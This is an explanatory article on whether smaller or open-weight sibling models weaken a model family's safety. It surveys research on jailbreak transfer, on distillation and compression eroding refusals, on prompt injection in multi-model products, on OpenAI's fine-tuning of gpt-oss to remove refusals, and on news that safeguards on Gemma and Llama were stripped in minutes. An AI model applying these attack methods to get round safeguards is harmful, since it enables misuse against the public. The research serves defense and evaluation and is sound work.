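# Smaller AI models and the safety of the model family they belong to

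## What a model family is, and how a small member could weaken it

A model family is a group of AI models that one developer releases under a common name or as one generation. The models usually come in several sizes and share data or training methods. Most families now on sale consist of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Members of the same family are called siblings. The largest sibling usually has the strongest protection against misuse and the smaller ones often have less, which raises the question of whether a cheap, lightly protected sibling makes the whole family less safe.

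GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2026, has three members. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a capable, lower-cost model, and Luna as the fastest and cheapest. The number marks the generation, and the names mark tiers of capability, which OpenAI can update on separate schedules, according to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

Developers sell siblings mainly because many jobs don't need the flagship. Customers pay by the token, a unit of text usually a little shorter than a word. At launch, a million tokens of output cost $30 from Sol, $15 from Terra and $6 from Luna. On July 30, Terra's price fell to $12 and Luna's to $1.20, a twenty-fifth of Sol's unchanged price, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). OpenAI estimates that Luna matches the leading models of a year earlier at about 6%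 of the cost per task and nearly nine times the speed. Luna is capable enough to sort customer messages or summarize documents. OpenAI also suggests using two siblings together on a programming job, with Sol planning the work and Luna writing the code and running the tests.

### Where small models come from

A developer can train a small model from scratch on much the same data as the large one. It can also use distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher" model. Or it can compress a finished model, either by pruning (removing some of the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts) or by quantization (storing those numbers less precisely).

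In practice, developers combine these methods. *Ministral 3*, a 2026 report on a family of small models from the French developer Mistral, describes one example in detail. Mistral pruned a parent model from 24 billion parameters to 14 billion by removing the layers and dimensions that mattered least. It then trained the pruned model to match the parent's predictions, pruned the result to 8 billion, and repeated the process to reach 3 billion. *Ministral 3* reports that the training used one to three trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3. On MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, the parent scored 81.0, the 14-billion model 79.4 and the 3-billion model 70.7.

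So knowledge survives the shrinking fairly well. But a language model typically learns to decline harmful requests in post-training, a later and much shorter stage than the one in which it acquires its knowledge. Mistral post-trained each of its small models separately, with a different and stronger teacher, so their refusals presumably depend a good deal on that stage and can't be inferred from the parent alone.

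Compression can also damage refusals that a model already has. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) applied seven compression methods, some in more than one setting, to two models of seven and eight billion parameters and measured how much of each original's performance and safety remained. Across 17 combinations of method and model, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was almost zero (−0.04). A quantized Llama model kept 99.9% of its knowledge score but only 84% of its safety score, while a pruned version of the same model lost more than half its reasoning score and none of its safety score. The safety score combines resistance to misuse with a penalty for needless refusals, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become easier to misuse. Still, a developer can learn very little about a compressed model's safety by checking only its performance.

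A safe teacher does not guarantee a safe student either. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) tested distillation intended to make a student more resistant to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its training taught it to refuse. In its tests, 3.1% of jailbreaks worked on the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini. On the student, Qwen3-8B, 5.7% worked before distillation and 8.3% afterwards. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on benign tasks can also erode a student's existing refusals, mainly because of how the student's training examples are formatted rather than what the teacher wrote. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) finds that the teacher's size and ability do not reliably predict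 how safe the student turns out.

A teacher may also pass on traits through data unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher to love wolves, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student on the numbers alone. They used LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. The share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% when the student trained and answered under its default standing instructions, and to as much as 97.9% when it did so under instructions that called it ChatGPT. In both cases the share fell back to about 13% when the researchers removed those instructions before questioning the student, and for the traits they tested the effect vanished when they trained all the parameters. This kind of inheritance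 seems too fragile to be a major reason to worry about siblings, and a fondness for wolves is quite different from a willingness to help with weapons. But the usual tests of distilled models would miss it because, as *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out, they check whether the student can do the teacher's tasks and not whether it also picked up the teacher's safety traits.

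### Layers of safeguards, and why a small model may get fewer

A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving harmful help. GPT-5.6 has several. First, the model is trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI also uses classifiers, which are separate models or detectors that flag or block harmful requests and answers. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity, and if it does, a slower reasoning model judges whether to block the answer. OpenAI also monitors accounts for suspicious patterns across conversations, and it reserves the most sensitive abilities for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Another kind of classifier, which Sol and Terra have but Luna doesn't, reads the model's internal activity while it writes and can stop an answer midway.

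The obvious reason to protect a small model less is that it can do less damage. Anthropic (2026), for instance, released its small Claude Haiku 5.5 with narrower biology safeguards than the larger Opus 5.5 because it judged Haiku much less capable in biology.

Cost could also leave a small model with weaker safeguards. A guard that reads only the request is cheap but misses a lot. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* that one widely used guard of this type caught 71.6% of the prompts that a particular automated attack had produced against a large Llama model. A guard that also reads the answer has more information, but the operator must pay to generate the answer and then to check it. If the check costs the same for both models, it is twenty-five times as large relative to Luna's price as to Sol's. Detectors of internal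 activity add further expense because activity patterns differ from model to model, so OpenAI has to train and tune each detector separately.

Safeguards also turn away legitimate users. OpenAI estimates that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and it acknowledges that they interfere with harmless work. In ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, it lets users quickly retry a request on a less capable model. That model's lighter safeguards help make Sol tolerable to use, and a developer who tightened safeguards equally on both models would lose this benefit.

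### Four claims inside one worry

The idea that a weak member endangers its model family contains four claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. All four rely on the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful output, according to a stated grader. This rate means little unless you know which safeguards were running. OpenAI tested the best general-purpose jailbreak that its automated search had found against Sol on a set of cybersecurity tasks. Under the jailbreak, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with blocking switched off, 10.0% with the safeguards of the time switched on, and 0% after further repairs. The 0% result applies only to that one attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that knew more about the safeguards than a real attacker would, found new general-purpose jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within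 hours.

The first claim is that the small model serves as a surrogate, an accessible model on which an attacker develops attacks meant for a less accessible one. This depends on transfer, the success of an attack developed on one model when someone uses it on another. Cai and colleagues define transfer formally for a prompt $p$, an original model $f_{\text{orig}}$, a new model $f_{\text{new}}$ and a test $c$ that is true when a response is harmful. The prompt transfers when both $c(f_{\text{orig}}(p))$ and $c(f_{\text{new}}(p))$ are true. They recount earlier work in which prompts built on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1, and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5. Those targets are years old, but the result weakens a simple version of the claim, because neither Vicuna nor Guanaco was a sibling of any target. For the surrogate claim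 to hold, attacks developed on a sibling must transfer better than attacks developed on an unrelated model that the attacker could use instead. Shared training doesn't guarantee transfer, since *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that a jailbreak that works on one model can fail on another trained identically. The attacker also needs something from the small model that the large one withholds, such as its parameters or many cheap attempts without a ban. Finally, the attack has to get past any extra classifiers that guard the large model, which the attacker can't test by using the small one.

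An attacker may instead have no interest in the large model and simply want an answer from somebody. In that case the small model is one more target. Suppose an attack succeeds on one sibling for a share $p_1$ of harmful requests and on another for a share $p_2$. If the successes are independent, the chance that at least one sibling answers is

$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

With both shares at 10%, that comes to 19%. If the two siblings always give way on the same requests, the chance stays at 10% and the second target adds nothing. The extra-target claim therefore depends on siblings having different weak spots. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) finds some that do, since trying several members of one family raises an attacker's success, though only modestly when the members also belong to the same version. The claim also depends on the small model's answer being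 good enough to use, which the formula leaves out.

In the helper claim, the attacker uses both models and jailbreaks at most the weaker one. He splits a harmful project into pieces, gives the large model the difficult pieces that look innocent, and gives the small model the pieces that the large one would refuse. This works only if the pieces the large model would refuse are easy enough for the small one, the difficult pieces don't reveal the purpose, and the two models together can achieve more than either could alone. OpenAI concedes that tests of a single model can't cover every way of combining it with other tools, but that isn't evidence that such combinations succeed. It is also unclear why the helper should come from the same family. An open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, might work just as well, and nobody could cut off the attacker's access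 by suspending an account.

The last claim concerns products, and here the user may be the victim. In an assistant, for example, a small model might read web pages and pass summaries to a large model that can send email. An outsider could hide instructions in a page to redirect whatever reads it, an attack known as prompt injection. The small model is the weak part only if it follows such instructions more often than the large one would, its output reaches something with real authority, like the email account, and nothing on the way catches the problem. Size is an imperfect guide to the first condition. On OpenAI's injection test for search and function calls, where 1 is perfect, the mid-sized Terra scored 0.946, ahead of Sol at 0.910 and Luna at 0.897. The other two conditions depend on the product's design, which tests of the model alone don't measure.

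### Marginal effect

A small model that is much easier to jailbreak than its flagship does not necessarily make the family less safe. One reason is that danger depends on a model's ability as well as its willingness to comply. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) estimates a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its propensity to answer dangerous questions by a measure of its ability. Suppose a small model complies with 60% of harmful requests and gets 10% of those right, while the flagship complies with 10% and gets 80% of those right. The small model then gives usable help 6% of the time and the flagship 8%, so by this measure the small model is less dangerous even though it is easier to jailbreak. The measure is a rough proxy, as the paper acknowledges, because it infers dangerous ability from harmless questions.

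The other difficulty is that a release has to be judged by its marginal effect, meaning what it adds to an attacker's options beyond the models already available. On OpenAI's internal hacking challenges, Luna did better than GPT-5.4 and worse than GPT-5.5, both older models. An attacker who can already get comparable help from GPT-5.5 gains little skill from Luna, however easy it is to get past Luna's safeguards. But some harms, such as sending fraudulent messages by the million, depend more on volume than on skill, and for those an 80% price cut may matter more than test scores.

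The right baseline also depends on the claim. A surrogate adds risk only if it works better than the other surrogates an attacker could use, and a helper adds risk only if it is more useful than the open-weight models the attacker could download. The baseline for a small model inside a product is whatever the builder would have used instead, which might be the flagship or a rival's small model with worse protection. A sibling that resists jailbreaks well can still add risk on some of these comparisons, for example if its parameters are public and attacks developed on it also work on the flagship.

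A serious objection to reasoning at the margin is that if every developer measures its new model against what the others already sell, each release can look nearly harmless while the help available to attackers keeps growing. If this sibling's marginal effect is small, withdrawing it alone would accomplish little, but the level of risk may still be unacceptable.

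## Do attacks on one model work on its siblings? Llama 2, Gemma and identically trained models

The surrogate claim depends on attacks transferring better between siblings than between unrelated models. The first tests of transfer, in 2023, seemed to show that it didn't matter whether models were related, because attacks developed on small open models worked on several companies' commercial models.

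### Attack strings that crossed between companies

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that searches for a short string of text, usually gibberish, that makes a model more likely to comply when added to a harmful request. The search uses gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. Computing them requires the model's parameters, so the search can't run directly on a closed model. Zou and colleagues ran it on three open models, two sizes of Vicuna and one of Guanaco, and looked for a single string that worked on all three and for many requests.

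The method got Vicuna to produce 99 of 100 harmful behaviors. The strings worked up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% of the time on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% of the time on Claude. The much higher earlier figure for Claude was for Claude 1, presumably an older version.

Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, and Zou and colleagues suggest that this may be why the strings worked so well against OpenAI's models. If they are right, distillation can make two models vulnerable to the same attacks even when different organizations built them.

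### Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B

Meade, Patel and Reddy, in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), repeated the search with 13 open models. For each source, which could be one model or a small group, they ran it three times for up to 24 hours, using the same 25 harmful requests throughout. A classifier called Llama-Guard judged whether the replies were harmful. Some of the models answer harmful requests without any attack, so the researchers measured only the rise in the attack success rate (ASR) that a string caused:

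$$\Delta\text{ASR}=\max(0,\ \text{ASR}_{\text{with string}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{without string}}).$$

Strings from the sources Zou and colleagues used sometimes worked on Guanaco 7B, Koala 7B and MPT 7B (7B means seven billion parameters). Six of the 13 models, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had been through preference training for safety, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. The average rise was close to zero on all six.

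The researchers then built strings directly on those six models. Strings from Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and strings from the 13B model failed on the 7B. People usually cite this result against transfer within a family, but the second failure is weak evidence because the 13B strings hardly worked on the 13B model itself. They raised the success rate there by only 4 percentage points on average, and two of the three had no effect. Their failure on the 7B model is therefore better evidence about the search that produced them than about transfer between the two models.

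The result is also consistent with the 2023 experiments. When Meade and colleagues followed the original setup, they got similar rates on the four open models that both groups had tested. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They reached a different conclusion because they tested a wider range of models. Two other automated attacks, BEAST and AutoDAN, transferred just as unevenly. Meade and colleagues claim only that these searches rarely find strings that break many preference-trained models, not that such strings cannot exist.

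Their work on distilled models bears more directly on small siblings. They took the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training, and trained it on the replies of the finished chat model. The student learned to refuse harmful requests but did not acquire its teacher's resistance to attack. An earlier version of the paper, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), reports that the student gave harmful replies to an average of 0.2% of plain harmful requests across five benchmarks, and the teacher gave none. After 100 steps of the attack search, strings built on the student had raised its attack success rate by at least 40 percentage points, while strings built on the teacher still had no effect.

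Preference training doesn't fully explain the difference. A 1.3-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained with it broke as quickly as a twin trained only on examples. They suspect that the model or its training data was too small. So a small distilled sibling may look as safe as its flagship on a test of plain requests and still be far easier to break. Being easier to break doesn't make it a good surrogate for the flagship, because strings transferred fairly often to the weakly trained models and almost never to the robust ones. Attacks developed on a weak model may work only on other weak models.

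### Strong attacks and similar models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) propose in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that whether a jailbreak transfers to another model depends on how strong it is on the source model and how similarly the two models represent text internally.

The researchers collected ten replies to each jailbreak from the attacked model and had a grading model score each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. The average score is the jailbreak's strength on the attacked model. The highest score is its success, which shows whether the jailbreak can work at all.

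To measure similarity, they fed 10,000 harmless prompts to both models and recorded each model's internal activity four-fifths of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they then listed the 100 other prompts that produced the most similar activity. If $G_A$ is the set of all such neighboring pairs in model A and $G_B$ the set in model B, the similarity is

$$\frac{|G_A\cap G_B|}{|G_A\cup G_B|}.$$

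Two models score high if they group the same prompts together, even if their internal numbers are completely different. The prompts are harmless, so the measure should not depend on how either model refuses.

Angell and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters, which gave 380 pairings of source and target. Each model received 10,329 adversarial prompts, made by applying 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. For each pairing, they calculated how well a prompt's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. The prediction was always good when the two models were very similar, but ranged from good to poor when they were dissimilar. The relationship between similarity and prediction quality was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

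This supports the idea that siblings make useful practice targets, to the extent that they are similar. But the statistic measures how well the source predicts which attacks will succeed, not how many will, so a very robust target could score high on it while resisting nearly every attack.

In the distillation experiment, the researchers changed the similarity themselves. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, and Qwen 2.5 14B on answers from Gemma 2 27B. The teachers answered only harmless questions, 52,000 in all. The students also trained on some of their own refusals to preserve their existing safeguards. Similarity between Gemma and its student rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and the other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher than before, including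 both known jailbreaks and new ones that the researchers optimized on the student.

Similarity may not fully explain the improvement in transfer. The gains in transfer did not closely follow the gains in similarity during training. The set of jailbreaks that counted as strong also changed as the student changed, which could explain part of the improvement.

When the researchers distilled one sibling into another, their similarity barely changed. They think siblings are already about as similar as the smaller one's capacity allows, since many small models are distilled from the large one or share its training data. If so, an attacker with access to a sibling already has a model that resembles the target. An attacker without one could create some of that resemblance by asking a closed model ordinary questions and training an open model on the answers. The experiment didn't compare such a student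 with a sibling, so it doesn't show which would be the better surrogate. As a defense, Angell and colleagues recommend classifiers outside the target model.

### Models that differ only by chance

Real sibling models differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell where their shared traits come from. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* removes most of those differences. It uses 25 data recipes, each a particular selection of pretraining text. Each recipe has three separately pretrained one-billion-parameter models, which differ only in the random seed that sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. The researchers gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, producing 150 models.

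They then tested every model on 3,212 jailbreak prompts and collected 20 replies to each. A model's score on a prompt is the share of its coherent replies that a classifier did not label as refusals. Two models therefore have two lists of 3,212 scores, and the question is how closely the lists agree. The researchers calculated the ordinary correlation $r$ and corrected it for the noise that comes from having only 20 replies per prompt:

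$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}}.$$

Here $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the reliabilities of the two lists, estimated by comparing each model's odd-numbered replies with its even-numbered ones. A corrected correlation of 1 would mean that the same prompts are relatively easy or hard for both models.

| What the two models share | Correlation | A prompt that reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other | The same attack template works best on both |
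|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run, data and safety training | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| Data and safety training | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Safety training only | 0.779 | 58.7% | not given |

"Reliably" here means at least nine times in ten. The templates are 91 standard wrappers for harmful requests.

Changing the pretraining run causes the largest drop, and changing the data as well adds only a little to it. The same order appeared in all 25 recipes, and models of 150 million and 300 million parameters showed a similar gap between shared and separate runs. Using different safety data for one recipe barely changed the gap.

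Sharing one particular set of pretrained parameters, as the near-identical pairs do, matters more than sharing a random seed. The researchers repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, with the same starting parameters and the same data in the same order. Models from the three runs correlated at only 0.844 on average. Tiny differences in how the processors carried out the arithmetic were apparently enough to change the course of training, so repeating the run didn't recreate the same pretrained parameters.

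Much of the correlation in the lower rows, where models are supposed to break on different jailbreaks, has nothing to do with ancestry, because almost any model refuses the bluntest requests and complies when given the strongest templates. On prompts that combine a known template with a known request, the researchers subtracted the general strength of each. The gap in correlation between models from the same run and models from separate runs on the same data then grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

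How these results apply to a real family depends on how the developer made its models. Two products built from the same pretrained model, with only a light change in later training, should be close to the first row of the table. A small model trained from scratch on the flagship's data has its own pretraining run, so the second row is the better guide. Its agreement with the flagship could be even lower, since the study compared only models of equal size. A pruned model, like the smaller members of the Mistral family, keeps some of its parent's parameters and might fall in between, but the study didn't test pruned models.

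By these numbers, an attacker who used a sibling from a separate training run instead of a model trained on different data would raise the correlation by only 0.032. This may understate the value of a sibling, because all the models measured had the same architecture and safety training, and an outsider's model would normally differ in both.

Strong attacks also transfer well between unrelated models. The researchers took the tenth of prompts that most often broke one model. Those prompts broke a model from another training run on the same data 93% as often, and a model trained on different data 92% as often. This fits Angell and colleagues' finding that an attack's strength on the source model matters for transfer. An attacker with a very strong jailbreak gains little from choosing a close relative, but a mediocre jailbreak may not transfer reliably between models that share only their training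 data.

The data recipe matters more for how often a model breaks. It accounts for 49% of the variation in the models' overall break rates, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the safety examples. A weak small model may therefore be a sign that its siblings are weak too, but it may not show which attacks would work on them.

The study's two main limitations are that its models have only one billion parameters, far fewer than any flagship, and that its classifier often mistook refusals for compliance. The classifier put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, which an audit reduced to 27.8%. Among four models whose replies the researchers labeled by hand, those from the same pretraining run still agreed with each other more than those from separate runs.

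### Four generations of Gemma

A reply that isn't a refusal isn't necessarily harmful, and the distinction matters a great deal for transfer. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, studied one model from each of the four generations of Gemma, Google's open-weight family. An automated search, run three times per model with different random seeds, evolved attacks and kept the best one it found for each combination of strategy, disguise and type of harm. An attack succeeded if a grading model judged that the reply was harmful and not a refusal.

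| Model | Parameters | Success of plain requests | Success of evolved attacks | Non-refusals to evolved attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 billion | 5.2% | 21.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 5.2% | 19.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 11.3% | 33.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 4.6% | 12.3% | 33.9% |

Mitra then replayed each model's collection of attacks on the other three. Success rates ranged from 1.4% to 7.9% overall, with 4.7% to 7.9% on Gemma 1, 4.5% to 6.7% on Gemma 3, and 1.4% to 2.8% on Gemma 4. Plain requests succeeded at least as often on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, and about as often on Gemma 1. This comparison is rough because the collections contain a different mix of requests.

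The collections also include attacks that had failed on their source model, which lowers the transfer rates, but even allowing for this, few attacks transferred. About a third of the attacks evolved on Gemma 3 worked on it, but only 2.4% of the whole collection worked on Gemma 4, so at most about one in fourteen of the successful attacks transferred.

If every non-refusal counted as a success, transferred attacks would have succeeded 49% to 52% of the time on Gemma 1, 44% to 46% on Gemma 3 and 14% to 18% on Gemma 4. The first version of the paper used this measure, which exaggerated harmful transfer by a factor of 6 to 16, according to an estimate in the revised version. The scores for the identically trained models are also based on non-refusal, so their high correlations don't show that equally many attacks would get harmful help from both models in a pair.

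The peak at Gemma 3 is suggestive at best. Every run against Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than every run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But with three runs per model, the standard test can't give a p-value below 0.10, and Mitra claims no statistical significance. The models also get larger with each generation, and Gemma 3 was the first to accept images, so the study can't separate the effects of age, size and design. The grading is also uncertain. In a sample of replies, the original grader called 46 harmful, and a larger model confirmed 34 of them. But across the whole sample, the two agreed only weakly on harm after correcting for chance.

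The models were weak in different areas, too. Attacks involving cybercrime succeeded 83% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2% of the time on Gemma 4, while the success rate for attacks involving misinformation fell only from 80% to 53%. What an attacker had learned from studying Gemma 3 would still have been useful against Gemma 4 for misinformation, but badly out of date for cybercrime.

### Shared habits in conversation

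A prompt that works on one model might fail on its sibling even if the same general approach works on both. Nihal, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of similarity in *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking*. They used a language model to steer conversations with 12 target models toward 300 harmful goals, with up to four turns per conversation. The conversations followed five patterns: hypothetical scenarios, personal stories, technical lessons, requests for information and joint problem-solving. A model's vulnerability profile consists of the attacks' success rates against it, by pattern and type of harm.

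Nihal and colleagues report that three Gemini models had almost identical profiles for disinformation, privacy and sexual content, and that the profiles of two GPT models correlated at around 0.9 for most combinations. Llama 2 7B and 13B also had similar profiles. Hypothetical scenarios worked best on both, succeeding 66% of the time on the 7B model and 59% on the 13B model. The newer Llama 3 8B had a different profile and was more vulnerable.

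This is compatible with attack strings failing to transfer between the two Llama 2 models. The conversational attacks adapted to each target's replies, so no fixed prompt was carried from one model to another. An attacker could still learn from the small sibling which approach to try first.

That knowledge is probably of little use when there are only five approaches, because trying all of them succeeded on 75% to 100% of the goals, depending on the model. A model's family is also an imperfect guide to which approach works best. Problem-solving worked best on Gemini 1.5 Flash, hypothetical scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Pro and technical lessons on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Requests for information worked best on both GPT models and on Claude 3 Haiku, which comes from a different company. The tests ran without the filters and human oversight that usually surround a commercial model, so the success rates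 are weak evidence about finished products.

### A small model as a warning

Defenders can use transfer too. If a prompt that breaks a large model tends to break small ones, an operator can test prompts on a small model first. Cai and colleagues built a safeguard on this idea. A tiny "draft" model writes 20 answers to the user's prompt, and Llama Guard 2, a later version of the classifier that Meade and colleagues used, checks each one. If it classifies more than 15% of the answers as unsafe, the large model never receives the prompt.

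The researchers generated 30,000 jailbreak prompts against large Llama, Qwen and Phi models and ran them on six small models with between 125 million and one billion parameters. Transfer was inconsistent, and many prompts produced an unsafe answer only some of the time. Even a few unsafe answers among the 20 drafts could serve as a warning of an attack, because harmless prompts almost never produced any.

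The draft method cut the rate of missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with the same classifier reading only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for gibberish strings like those Zou and colleagues introduced, but under 8% for AutoDAN's more fluent prompts. Compared with a classifier that reads the large model's full answer, the average reduction was 17.4%, but the standard deviation across settings was 44.7, so an operator can't assume that the draft method will do better in any given case.

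The savings in time were more consistent. The draft method rejected attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for the classifier that read only the prompt. Waiting for the full answer took from 8.8 seconds with Phi to more than five minutes with Qwen on the researchers' hardware. The draft method let through 98% of harmless prompts, about the same as the other two methods, and added 0.59% to the processing time for those prompts.

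The best draft models came from different families than the models they protected. The candidates included Llama 3.2 1B, a relative of the large Llama target, but the researchers built their safeguard with OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, which were more vulnerable to the transferred attacks. A defender wants a draft model that breaks easily under attack and is otherwise harmless. An attacker's surrogate is harder to find, because attacks must succeed and fail on it as they do on the target.

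An attacker who knows about the draft model could look for prompts that break the large model but not the small one. Cai and colleagues expect this to be difficult because the two models divide text into different tokens. But such prompts may not be rare. Among the identically trained models, about two in five of the prompts that reliably broke one model did not reliably break another trained separately on the same data, even though nobody had designed them to break only one.

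## Small open-weight siblings of closed models: gpt-oss and Gemma

The researchers who studied transfer developed most of their attacks on open-weight models because they needed the parameters or a very large number of attempts. An attacker targeting a closed flagship needs the same things, and some developers publish a smaller model that resembles their flagship. OpenAI keeps its best models on its own servers, but in August 2025 it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which have roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Google keeps Gemini closed but publishes Gemma, which it introduced as based on Gemini's research and technology. These open models have different names from their closed relatives, so they are siblings in a looser sense than Sol and Luna.

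A developer gives up most of its control over a model by publishing the parameters. Anyone can then run the model privately and try as many attacks as their hardware allows, and the developer has no account to suspend and no record of failed attempts. They can also inspect the model's internal activity and compute gradients. They can leave out any separate classifier and remove the model's own refusals through further training.

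A small hosted model can also reveal some of this. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues worked out some of the parameters of two small OpenAI models from the token probabilities that the company's interface returned, and OpenAI and Google then restricted what such interfaces reveal. In 2025, Labunets and colleagues built better prompt injections against Gemini models using the feedback that Google's fine-tuning interface gives customers.

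Someone could remove an open-weight model's safeguards and use it directly to cause harm, or use it to prepare attacks on its closed sibling. Using the two models together on one project is a separate problem. OpenAI's main safety tests of gpt-oss dealt with direct use.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that measuring how often a published model refuses harmful requests has a basic flaw, because a determined attacker will alter the model first. They therefore played the part of an attacker who has skilled engineers and at least a million dollars for computing, but who can't build a comparable model from scratch. To alter gpt-oss, they used the same system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning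 models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behavior the trainer wants.

The researchers worked on gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two gpt-oss models. Rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusal rate close to 0% while largely preserving its general ability. They also trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

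The researchers compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold in both fields, meaning the level of dangerous ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it.

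On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 once, by one point, and did worse on the rest. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. The hacking version barely improved on the original and never beat o3. Without hints, no model could break into any of the simulated computer networks.

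OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Both findings contributed to the decision to publish.

The true gaps may be larger or smaller than measured. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same dangerous training, so the comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added. But they used fairly little training data and simple tools, so a well-funded attacker might get more out of the model than they did. Attackers can also try repeatedly. The researchers estimated that 367 attempts per puzzle would solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. That many attempts might be practical for someone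 searching public code for weaknesses but would be conspicuous on a live system. Most of the biology questions were also harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

The altered model was also compared with a standard that would soon be outdated. By the time of the release, OpenAI was treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology. Wallace and colleagues warn that small open models may also reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

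Most of the gains in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, not from the specialized training. On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored above an expert baseline of roughly 20%. So if refusals are easy to remove, an attacker may not need OpenAI's resources to achieve much of the same gain.

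### Altered copies of Gemma and Llama

These safeguards take very little effort to remove. In May 2026, the Financial Times published tests it had run with Alice, an AI safety group, on open models without their original safeguards. The Irish Times ran a syndicated version of the article, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. An altered Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. The Financial Times itself used a free tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware.

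The tool's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He also claimed to have removed Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and a download doesn't show that anyone used a model to cause harm. The tests show that altered models comply with harmful requests, but not whether their answers would help someone carry out an attack. Some content, such as sexual stories about children, is harmful in itself. For weapons, the harm depends largely on whether the answers are correct and more useful than what the person could find elsewhere.

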